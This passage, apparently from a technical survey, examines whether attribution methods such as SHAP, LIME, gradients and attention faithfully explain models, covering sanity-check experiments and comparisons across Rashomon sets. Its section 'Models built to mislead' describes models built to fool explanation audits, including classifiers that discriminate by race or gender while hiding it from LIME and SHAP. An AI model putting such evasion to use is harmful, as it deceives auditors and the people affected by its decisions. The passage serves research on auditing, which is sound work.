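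For other models, the gradient can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can separate models that are nearly flat around an input from models that are not, with perfect sensitivity and specificity, whereas Integrated Gradients and SHAP have no such guarantee. How small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone. Günther and colleagues identify the missing information as a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, then a step of size $h$ changes the output by $h$ times the slope, with an error of at most $\beta h^2/2$.

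For $3x-2x^2$, the limit on how fast the slope can change is 4. At $x=1$ the slope is −1, so a step back to 0.9 should raise the output by 0.1, give or take 0.02, and the actual rise is 0.08. For a step back to 0, the same rule predicts a rise of 1, give or take 2, which is too imprecise to show whether the output will rise or fall. It actually falls by 1. A user who has the gradient and the limit can tell that the first prediction is reliable and the second is not.

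SHAP also becomes informative once the model is simple enough, for example when it is a decision tree of limited depth. In a tree of unlimited depth, tiny branches can produce almost any predictions at other points without affecting the SHAP values at the point being explained. Günther and colleagues show that the same problem arises with any finite number of explanations, so averaging SHAP values over many cases doesn't solve it. Their test of informativeness is easy to pass, since an explanation only has to rule out at least one pattern of predictions.

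The most dependable approach is to run the model on the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the question of whether an output responds at all when one feature moves within a range $\delta$. They assume that the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. Choose $n$ values at random, query the model at each, and conclude that it responds if any output changes. The test never raises a false alarm, and if the output somewhere changes by at least $\varepsilon$, the probability of detecting it is

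$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output over a 5% range. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may have to change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels. The impossibility proof for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds for functions whose rate of change is limited by $L$.

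Direct queries suggest a way of defining faithfulness that doesn't require anyone to see the reasoning process. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it relative to a stated family of interventions, such as deleting a word, and a tolerance $\xi$. Their first condition, agreement, is that the scores predict the effect of each intervention before anyone carries it out:

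$$|\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell|\le\xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the scores imply. The second condition, validity, is that the interventions produce inputs or internal states of a kind that occurred in training. Changing one feature alone in the two-point dataset above would fail this condition. Validity keeps the explanation from being judged on unusual inputs, but it also leaves the explanation untested on $(1,0)$, which is a problem for anyone who expects that input after deployment.

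Even for a single prediction, a claim that scores are faithful needs to state the interventions, because the same scores can be right for some and wrong for others. In the refused-loan example from Shanklin and colleagues, correcting the short credit history, the heavy use of credit or both lowers the log-odds of default by 4. Baseline Shapley gives each feature a score of 2, which is exactly right for correcting both but underestimates the effect of correcting only one by 2. Scores of 4 each would be exactly right for correcting only one but would overestimate the effect of correcting both by 4.

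Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company promoting an alternative to post-hoc explanation, so they have a stake in their criticisms of existing methods. They object that gradients measure the effects of tiny changes when people care about large ones, and that SHAP and similar methods often replace words with blanks the model has never seen. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in masked words, so a missing word is a familiar input. It also has a layer of labelled concepts just before the output, and each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a reported remainder. Removing a concept's contribution therefore changes the logit by exactly the stated amount. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

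Concept scores of this kind depend on the network's internal variables, so unlike SHAP or Integrated Gradients they can differ between two networks that compute the same function. However, the guarantee covers only the last step, from the concepts to the output, and not how the network computes the concepts. The labels can also be wrong even when the scores are calculated correctly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of removing it, but a reader would still misunderstand why the output changed.

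## Experiments that alter a model and watch its explanation

The proofs don't establish how attributions behave on the networks people train in practice. Experimenters can test this by changing a network in a known way and checking what happens to its explanation. Some have destroyed a network's ability to classify and checked whether the explanation changed, while others have tried to change the explanation without changing the predictions.

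### Destroying what a network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observed that many heat maps look like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, so its output can't explain a network's decision, even if it looks sensible. They devised two tests to catch explanation methods with the same defect.

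One test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The experimenter computes a heat map for an image, randomises the layer nearest the output, and computes the map again. The experimenter then does the same for each layer further down until no learned weights remain, comparing each new map with the original. The largest network in the study was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Before randomisation, its top five guesses included the right label 93.9% of the time.

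The other test randomises the data. The experimenter shuffles the training labels and trains a new network of the same design until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network performs no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels had nothing to do with the pictures. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps did not change however many layers of the network were random. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who compared networks by these maps could conclude that a network that recognises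 birds behaves like one with random weights.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The absolute maps stay similar because black pixels always score zero against a black baseline. Suppose 150 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit are lit. The 150 largest absolute scores will almost always belong to those pixels, whether the network is trained or random, so the top-150 overlap will be 1 even if the scores have nothing else in common.

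### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the tasks could produce these failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map should highlight the digit. An untrained network's map may highlight it too, because even random layers respond to shapes, and the two maps can then match even if the method has no fault. The same can happen with ImageNet, where most photographs have one object in the middle.

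They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. One task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of five classes. A network trained to 77% accuracy produced maps that highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both photographs. In another task, they trained one network to name a digit and a second to identify a shape drawn beside it, each to 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on both tasks.

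The evidence is mostly example maps, but these are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the model. For an ordinary photograph of a bird, however, a user still couldn't use the method to tell a trained network from a random one. A method's pass or failure therefore applies only to the kind of task tested. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 paper, reports that the outcome also depends on the technique for randomising the weights.

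### Noise and surviving layers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) gave two explanations for conflicting test results. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly in the randomisation test, but they beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Both explanations seem sound, though five of the six researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation and so had a stake in the answer.

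Noise lowers the similarity score, SSIM, because its formula contains the covariance between the two maps, which is zero on average if the maps are unrelated noise. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore do extremely well on a test that counts low similarity as success. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise.

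The other is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a stretch of lake in a photograph, nothing above them can, and an accurate map should give the lake a low score before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed a unit with random weights. Binder and colleagues' formula implies that when the active group's contribution is positive, the quieter group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

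Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should therefore stay similar too, but it would score worse on the test for that similarity.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether an explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Random numbers would pass even this limited check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the 2018 checks necessary but not sufficient, which is about the strongest claim that can be made for them.

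### Later versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried two repairs to the randomisation test. The first averages each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing explanations. Averaging reduced the noise in the gradient methods' maps, which then looked much more alike before and after randomisation, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies they should.

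The second repair doesn't compare maps at all. It sorts the scores in an explanation $e$ into $B$ bins, measures how evenly they are spread, and calculates the relative increase once every layer is random:

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log p_b,\qquad q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$, and $\hat e$ is the explanation of the random network, which should be more disordered. This measure ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. The explanations from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed the yes-or-no version. But the new measure also ranked random attributions above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad in some settings, by small margins, which is a reason not to trust its rankings much either.

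Researchers still run the test, and the result can still depend on the choice of similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation. After randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests that hardly anything had changed. But the overlap between their top 10% of image patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. As in the earlier example of two loan models, cosine similarity missed a change in the ranking. This is a particular risk for smooth maps with no negative scores.

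*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a different disagreement between similarity measures. When the last three layers of a network were randomised, only SSIM showed a change for one family of methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and reports similarity after randomising all the layers. No layer then keeps its trained weights, but noise can still lower the rank correlation that the paper uses instead of SSIM.

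*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, shows how hard a partial failure is to interpret. SmoothGrad's maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifier was randomised, and 0.81 after the last block of layers was randomised too. The study concludes that much of the map reflects low-level image structure rather than what the classifier learned. But the correlation fell to 0.32 once the next few layers were randomised, and those layers had also learned from the photographs. SmoothGrad may have depended more on them than on the later layers.

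### Changing attention while keeping the prediction

The opposite experiment holds predictions fixed and changes the explanation. It became famous through a dispute over attention, a component of many language models. In the models at issue, attention gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1. The model then makes its prediction from a weighted average of the words' internal representations $h_t$:

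$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

People often treated the words with high attention weights as the reasons for a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on bidirectional recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time in both directions. They measured the rank correlation between the attention weights and gradient scores. It averaged 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both.

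Jain and Wallace replaced a network's attention weights while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. One review called a film "a waste of time", and the original attention fell heavily on "waste". An alternative set of weights emphasised "was", but the network scored the review 0.01, strongly negative, with either set. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the score by 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts and concluded that attention weights shouldn't serve as explanations.

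This is partly because a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each $h_t$. In the extreme case where every $h_t$ is the same vector $h$, the weighted average is $h$ whatever the weights are.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no actual model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached attention from the network that computes it and searched for new weights separately for each text. The film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the network reduces each review to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. Attention could still offer one explanation among several.

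They also checked whether attention mattered by giving every word equal weight. In classifying news topics, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network barely needs attention, showing that different weights give the same prediction is weak evidence about attention in networks that do need it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete second models to copy the original's predictions while using very different attention weights. This worked on the two-class tasks they studied, though the weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's had. To compare the two sets of weights, they fed each to a simple network that processes every word separately. The table lists the network's F1 scores.

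| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets. The second model's weights did worse than equal weights on single sentences and film reviews, so they were poor guides to which words carry the meaning. They could still describe the second model's own computation accurately, because that model may have learned to store information at unusual positions. They count against attention as a method only if we accept Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning.

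Critics disagree about how hard it was to find the second models. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that these models had to copy the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which probably pushed them towards similar attention. But *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not produce different attention with the same training procedure for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that two-class tasks leave attention unusually free to vary.

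More recent evidence covers the opposite case, in which behaviour changes but attention doesn't. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the share of attention on the forbidden word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" got 0.006 either way. These are averages over many attention components, so they could hide a difference in a few of them, but a user couldn't tell from the average attention map whether the model would comply.

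### Models built to mislead

Other researchers have trained or built whole models to produce misleading attributions. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three standard ImageNet classifiers to change their heat maps in a chosen way. The maps shifted away from the relevant objects throughout the validation set, while accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points. The change also appeared in explanation methods that the training hadn't targeted.

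Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or gender but ignored both on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. One used the same German credit data as the refused loan. LIME correctly ranked race or gender first for classifiers without this disguise, but almost never did so for the disguised ones. SHAP was harder to fool, but it also often ranked an irrelevant feature first.

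These classifiers exploit the fact that two models can agree on all the data and differ elsewhere, as models A and B did in the two-point example, where they gave opposite answers at $(1,0)$. LIME and the common version of SHAP run the model on combinations of features that no real applicant has, so its builder can choose how it behaves there without affecting any real decision. Gradients have a related weakness. Most tiny changes to a photograph's pixels produce an image that no camera would take, and a network's slope in those directions can change greatly while its answers on real photographs stay the same.

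Some cases work differently. Jain and Wallace changed attention inside the network on real texts, and Lerma and Lucas moved a heat map by altering the logits without changing any probability on any possible input.

A lender who wants to hide discrimination has a reason to build such a model, so an auditor shouldn't accept a clean LIME report as proof that the lender ignores gender. In Slack and colleagues' example, comparing real decisions for men and women would expose the rule.

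These models show that good accuracy on the data doesn't determine a model's explanation. If ordinary models have similar explanations, something else about their design or training must be responsible. Like the counterexamples in the proofs, these models don't show how often ordinary training leads to misleading explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a small test of whether models that behave alike have similar explanations. They trained eight models in the ordinary way from different random starting points and compared their attention weights with the original model's. The weights stayed close for single film-review sentences but varied widely for records of patients without diabetes, even though no one had tried to manipulate them. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this to argue that the manipulated weights were less remarkable than they looked. But the result counts more heavily against expecting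 similar behaviour to bring similar explanations, because ordinary training alone produced widely different weights.

### Preferences built into the methods

Explanations can also look alike because the method is biased towards certain parts of the input. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured this bias using 20-token texts made of punctuation marks or a few common words. They labelled the texts at random, so there was nothing to learn. They trained the language models BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times each, and the models performed at chance level, as expected. The researchers then applied six attribution methods and recorded which token each method ranked highest in each text.

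If the texts contain no signal, the top token should fall equally often at each of the 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from that pattern, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. On texts made of full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. For ModernBERT, the gradient was strongly biased towards the first token. Some methods were also biased towards particular symbols. In one dataset, where every text contained the same punctuation marks in a different order, the gradient scored 0.56 for this second bias on ModernBERT.

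A shared preference of this kind would make unrelated models look more similar than they are. Suppose a method independently picks the first token in 60% of texts for each of two models. The models' top tokens will then match in at least 36% of texts. With no bias, they would match in 5% of 20-token texts. A researcher who didn't know about the preference could mistake the extra agreement for evidence that the models had learned the same thing.

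Kamp and colleagues compared methods and random starting points but didn't measure how similar BERT's explanations were to ModernBERT's. Their results suggest that two models won't always share a bias, since BERT's explanations mostly leaned towards the end of the text. The bias also varied between training runs. Two models' explanations are therefore more likely to be falsely similar when the models share a design, while models of different designs could have explanations that look different even when neither has learned anything.

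It is hard to say how much of this bias comes from the method, because a network that has learned nothing useful can still respond more to some positions than to others. Kamp and colleagues argue that at least part of the bias comes from the method, since different methods show different biases on the same trained network. The methods that disagreed most with the rest also tended to be the most biased.

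The biases were smaller on a task the models could learn. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to recognise statements about cause and effect, with F1 scores above 0.98, and presented the same three sentences in every possible order. An unbiased method's top word should fall in each position equally often. For ModernBERT on causal texts, LIME deviated from this by 0.01 and a version of SHAP by 0.11. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because there were three positions instead of 20.

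Someone comparing two models' attributions can estimate how much similarity to expect from the attribution method and the models' design alone. They can train a copy of each model on shuffled labels, a technique Adebayo and colleagues used, and compare the copies' attributions on the same inputs. If the original models' attributions are no more alike than the copies' are, their similarity gives no reason to think that the models learned the same thing.

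## Comparisons of large collections of trained models

Manipulated models show how far explanations and behaviour can come apart. To find out how far they usually do, researchers have trained large numbers of models in ordinary ways and compared their explanations. Many of these comparisons use a Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind whose error on a task is within a small margin of the best:

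$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ L(f)\le L^*+\epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models, $L(f)$ is a model's error on held-out data, $L^*$ is the lowest error in the family and $\epsilon$ is the margin. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Nobody can list every good neural network, so researchers train as many as they can and keep the ones that do well.

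Models can be similarly accurate without behaving similarly. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the random choices made during training. For up to about half of the test images, at least two of the networks within three percentage points of the best accuracy assigned different labels. For this reason, many studies compare explanations only on inputs where the models give the same answer.

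### Thirty thousand small networks

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, used an existing collection of 30,000 small image classifiers for each of four datasets. The networks had the same three-layer design and random seed but different hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). These settings were drawn at random, so Karimi and colleagues could compare their effects as they would compare treatments in a medical trial. They asked how much changing a setting, such as the optimiser, altered a network's prediction for a given image and how much it altered the explanation.

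Predictions and heat maps are lists of numbers, so the researchers needed a measure of the distance between two lists $a$ and $b$. They used

$$d(a,b)=k(a,a)-2k(a,b)+k(b,b),\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 for identical lists and approaches 2 as they move apart. They then calculated the correlation between the changes in predictions and the changes in explanations. If an explanation reflects the prediction, the settings that alter one a lot should also alter the other a lot. For reference they included an artificial method called Identity, whose "explanation" is simply a copy of the prediction. It tells a user nothing, but its correlation is a perfect 1.

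None of the four real methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM) came close to Identity. The highest correlations were around 0.5. Among the least accurate CIFAR-10 networks, which did about as well as guessing, the explanations changed from one network to another but the predictions barely did.

Karimi and colleagues also estimated how much of the influence on an explanation passes through the prediction. They shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed each network's explanation for its newly assigned prediction, and calculated the correlation again. Any correlation that remained could not have come through the network's own prediction, so they subtracted it from the original correlation and used the difference as a rough measure of the influence that passes through the prediction.

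Because of this subtraction, an explanation can track predictions better in more accurate networks and still move further from the ideal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a method's correlation is 0.2 in mediocre networks and 0.1 after shuffling, so the part that passes through the prediction is 0.1. In better networks the correlation might be 0.4, but 0.35 after shuffling, which leaves only 0.05. The gap from the ideal also widens if Identity's own remainder grows faster than the method's. Karimi and colleagues report this pattern for the gradient and Integrated Gradients. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, very little of the influence passed through the prediction at any level of accuracy.

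The paper is inconsistent about the best networks. Its text summarises the correlation for the gradient and Integrated Gradients as rising with accuracy, but two figure captions report that it falls in the top 1%. Both can be right if the correlation rises over most of the accuracy range and falls at the top, but then the summary doesn't hold for the networks that matter most to the paper's argument. The fall is also hard to interpret, because the top 1% contains only 300 networks per dataset and their predictions are very similar, which tends to lower a correlation regardless of the explanations. Sorting by accuracy also undoes some of the randomisation. A network with a poor optimiser probably reached the top group because its other settings were good, so the settings in that group are no longer independent.

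Karimi and colleagues worry about the top group because accurate models are the ones people deploy. But on CIFAR-10 the models in that group were only 50% to 57% accurate, while the larger networks that Apicella and colleagues trained on the same images averaged about 86%.

Using Identity as the ideal has a more basic problem. An attribution method receives the network, the image and the class to explain, so when the image is fixed, hyperparameters can affect the explanation only through the trained network or its prediction. Any influence that bypasses the prediction must come from something else about the network, such as its reasoning or its behaviour on nearby inputs, which an explanation is supposed to reveal. In the two-point example, models A and B made the same predictions on the data, and SHAP with the correlation broken correctly distinguished them, yet this measure would count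 the difference as a defect. Karimi and colleagues let the user decide which influences are legitimate. Their results are good evidence that similar predictions don't guarantee similar explanations, but much weaker evidence that the explanations are wrong.

### Trees against linear models

Karimi and colleagues compared networks of a single design. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, published in March 2026, compares models of different kinds, or hypothesis classes. For each of 24 tabular datasets, the study trained four models built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and one linear model, logistic regression. It then compared SHAP values between pairs of models on the test cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no answer (68.3% on average). This produced 93,510 comparisons.

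In 35.4% of comparisons, the models' feature rankings disagreed substantially, which the study defines as a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the linear model. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of the top three features. On a dataset about predicting income, XGBoost's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would be alarmed by the second list but not the first, although the two models made the same predictions.

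A cut-off of 0.5 is not always a good guide to whether people would notice a difference. In the study's example, all the models rate a defendant as likely to reoffend, but XGBoost ranks prior convictions first and age second, while logistic regression reverses them. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.30 for this pair, but the formula gives about 0.66 for the six features listed, if each model's unlisted feature is ranked last. The two explanations would therefore count as agreeing under the 0.5 cut-off, even though each would give the defendant a different main reason. The error in the reported correlation doesn't affect the large comparison.

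Some of the gap between trees and linear models may come from the explanation methods. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Its proofs describe TreeSHAP as conditioning on the data, whereas KernelSHAP normally treats features as independent, and in the two-point example that difference alone changed the attributions of a single model. When the study used LIME for every model, on five of the datasets, the gap in average correlation was only 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on all 24. The study attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of linear approximations, which make all models look more linear. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the gap shrank because both kinds of model were measured the same way.

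### A theorem that applies too widely

The study also offers a theorem to show that more data won't close the gap. The theorem applies when the true relationship in the data contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. According to the theorem, pairs of tree models that make the same predictions will then agree in their SHAP values more than a tree model and a linear model do, by at least some fixed amount.

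The first step of the proof is that two tree models that make the same predictions on more and more data become the same function, so their SHAP values converge and the rank correlation approaches 1. The second step is that a tree model and a linear model can't converge like this, because a feature's SHAP value depends on the value of the other feature in a tree model that has learned the interaction, but not in a linear model.

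The argument about trees requires only that SHAP values depend on the function and the data, so it also applies to other kinds of model. If a tree model and a linear model make the same predictions on more and more data, their SHAP values would have to converge too. A linear model can't reproduce an interaction everywhere, but if the tree model does and the linear model doesn't, their outputs differ and the pair no longer meets the theorem's condition.

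The theorem might hold if "the same predictions" means the same yes-or-no decisions, while SHAP explains the scores behind them. For example, suppose two lenders approve anyone who scores above 0.5. The first gives 0.4 for a steady job and 0.2 for savings, and the second gives 0.2 for a steady job and 0.4 for savings. Both approve exactly the applicants who have a job and savings, so their decisions always match. If half of applicants have a steady job and half, independently, have savings, the SHAP values of job and savings for a successful applicant are 0.2 and 0.1 at the first lender and 0.1 and 0.2 at the second. The rank correlation between the two explanations is therefore −1.

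Under this reading, the trees no longer converge simply because they make the same decisions, since the two lenders are both linear and still disagree completely. The trees would converge if both had learned the true probabilities, which a linear model can't do when there is an interaction. The theorem could then hold, but the result would be less surprising, because the tree and the linear model would be computing different scores and SHAP would correctly reflect that.

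### Perfect agreement between near-copies

What the study calls its central result comes from a smaller experiment with 20 datasets, in which all the models trained on the same data. XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of cases, with an average rank correlation of 0.369. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, with no variation. The study concludes that the kind of model accounts for the whole gap.

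A correlation of exactly 1.000 is suspicious. With its default settings, XGBoost uses every row and every feature to build each tree, so changing the seed has almost no effect. The two models were probably identical or very nearly so. If they were, the experiment shows only that SHAP gives the same explanation for the same model twice, not that different tree models agree. The large comparison is better evidence of whether they do. In that comparison, even XGBoost and LightGBM, which work in much the same way, had a correlation of 0.734, and XGBoost and the random forest had a correlation of 0.612.

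A further experiment in the study included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Models of the same kind agree more on average, but two neural networks were nearly as likely to disagree substantially as a linear model and a tree. The study acknowledges that its account doesn't explain this and suggests that the randomness of training does.

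Tree models can also disagree badly once their training is properly random. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained 100 boosted tree models to identify which object in a street scene had caused a car's action. Each model used random subsets of the data and features, and their performance differed by no more than 2%. The researchers measured agreement between the models' SHAP rankings with Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For $m$ models, it converts to an average rank correlation between pairs:

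$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

The average $W$ was 0.32, which gives a correlation of 0.31. That is lower than the 0.415 between trees and linear models in the larger study, although the data are too different for a direct comparison. Part of the disagreement arose because models sometimes picked different objects, so their explanations were of different choices. Among models that picked the object human annotators had marked as relevant, $W$ rose to 0.40. For 32 graph neural networks, which process the whole scene at once, $W$ was only 0.07, or 0.14 when they were right.

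The models' scores on another measure, Fleiss' kappa, are only limited evidence that they agreed better about the few most important features. The scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, but the study's version of kappa assumes that chance would label half of all features important. Under that assumption, models that each chose one of the 42 features at random would score 0.91.

### Which random choices matter

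Apicella and colleagues separately tested the three sources of randomness in their networks' training: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage overfitting. For each source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that respect, and they trained another 100 in which all three varied. They repeated this for three tabular datasets and two image datasets, with four batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes between updates). They then compared the top-scoring features for pairs of networks that gave an input the same label. They scored the features using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes.

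On tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally had the least similar explanations. Changing the data order or the dropout made less difference, and varying everything at once gave results close to those for initial weights alone. Finding the same explanation after retraining a model from the same initial weights is therefore an easy test to pass. The networks that differed in data order or dropout all started from one set of weights, so it's unclear whether another set would have given the same result.

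The size of the Rashomon set was a poor guide to how much its models disagreed. On tabular data, varying the initial weights tended to produce fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more in both their predictions and their explanations. On images, including less accurate networks in the set barely changed how similar the explanations were. A developer can't assume that explanations are stable because few models were accurate enough to qualify, or that a stricter accuracy requirement will make explanations agree.

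The three sources of randomness also differed less on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that image networks may learn similar visual features whatever their starting point, but they used one design for images and another for tables, so they can't separate the effect of the design from that of the data. They also suggest that accidental overlap is more likely on images because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 picture contains about 307 values. This seems to be a mistake, because two random selections of 10% of the features overlap by 10% on average, however many features there are.

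Apicella and colleagues warn against treating low overlap in any of these comparisons as proof that two networks work differently inside. Neither their study nor the others had an independent record of how the networks worked.

### Checking disagreements against the models

One partial remedy is to change the inputs and see whether the models respond as their explanations imply. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) borrows metamorphic testing from software engineers, who use it when they don't know a program's correct output. The method checks a relation that should hold between several outputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that the program gives the same value for π − 1.3.

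The researchers trained 85 models to predict California house prices and another 85 to predict red wine ratings. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine, all built from decision trees. They then computed SHAP and LIME attributions for 50 test inputs, shifted one feature at a time and checked five relations.

Two of these relations bear directly on using explanations to compare models. The first is that if two models have the same top feature, shifting it should move both predictions in the same direction. This usually held, with failure rates of 1% to 2% for houses and 14% for wine. The second is that if two models have different top features, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. With SHAP, the top features differed in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine, and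 the relation failed in 76% and 66% of those, respectively.

Chance alone would produce a failure rate of about 75%, because the relation requires two conditions to hold at once and each has an even chance of holding. When SHAP gave different main reasons for two good models, the difference was therefore almost no guide to which model was more sensitive to which feature. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations within a Rashomon set are often artefacts of the explanation method.

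That may be right, but the result has at least two other possible explanations. If a model's two leading features have nearly equal scores, a trivial difference between models can swap their order, and there would be no real difference in sensitivity to find. SHAP values also don't measure sensitivity to a shift, as the curve $3x-2x^2$ showed earlier, so SHAP could describe both models correctly by its own definition and still fail the test. The practical conclusion is the same in each case for anyone who uses the scores to predict what a change would do.

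Other results concern single models. Of the tested features that the explanations rated unimportant, 26% to 33% still affected the prediction or the explanation by more than the permitted amount. The ratio between the top two scores failed to match the ratio of the two features' effects in 33% to 70% of tests, so an explanation can rank features correctly and still misstate how large their effects are.

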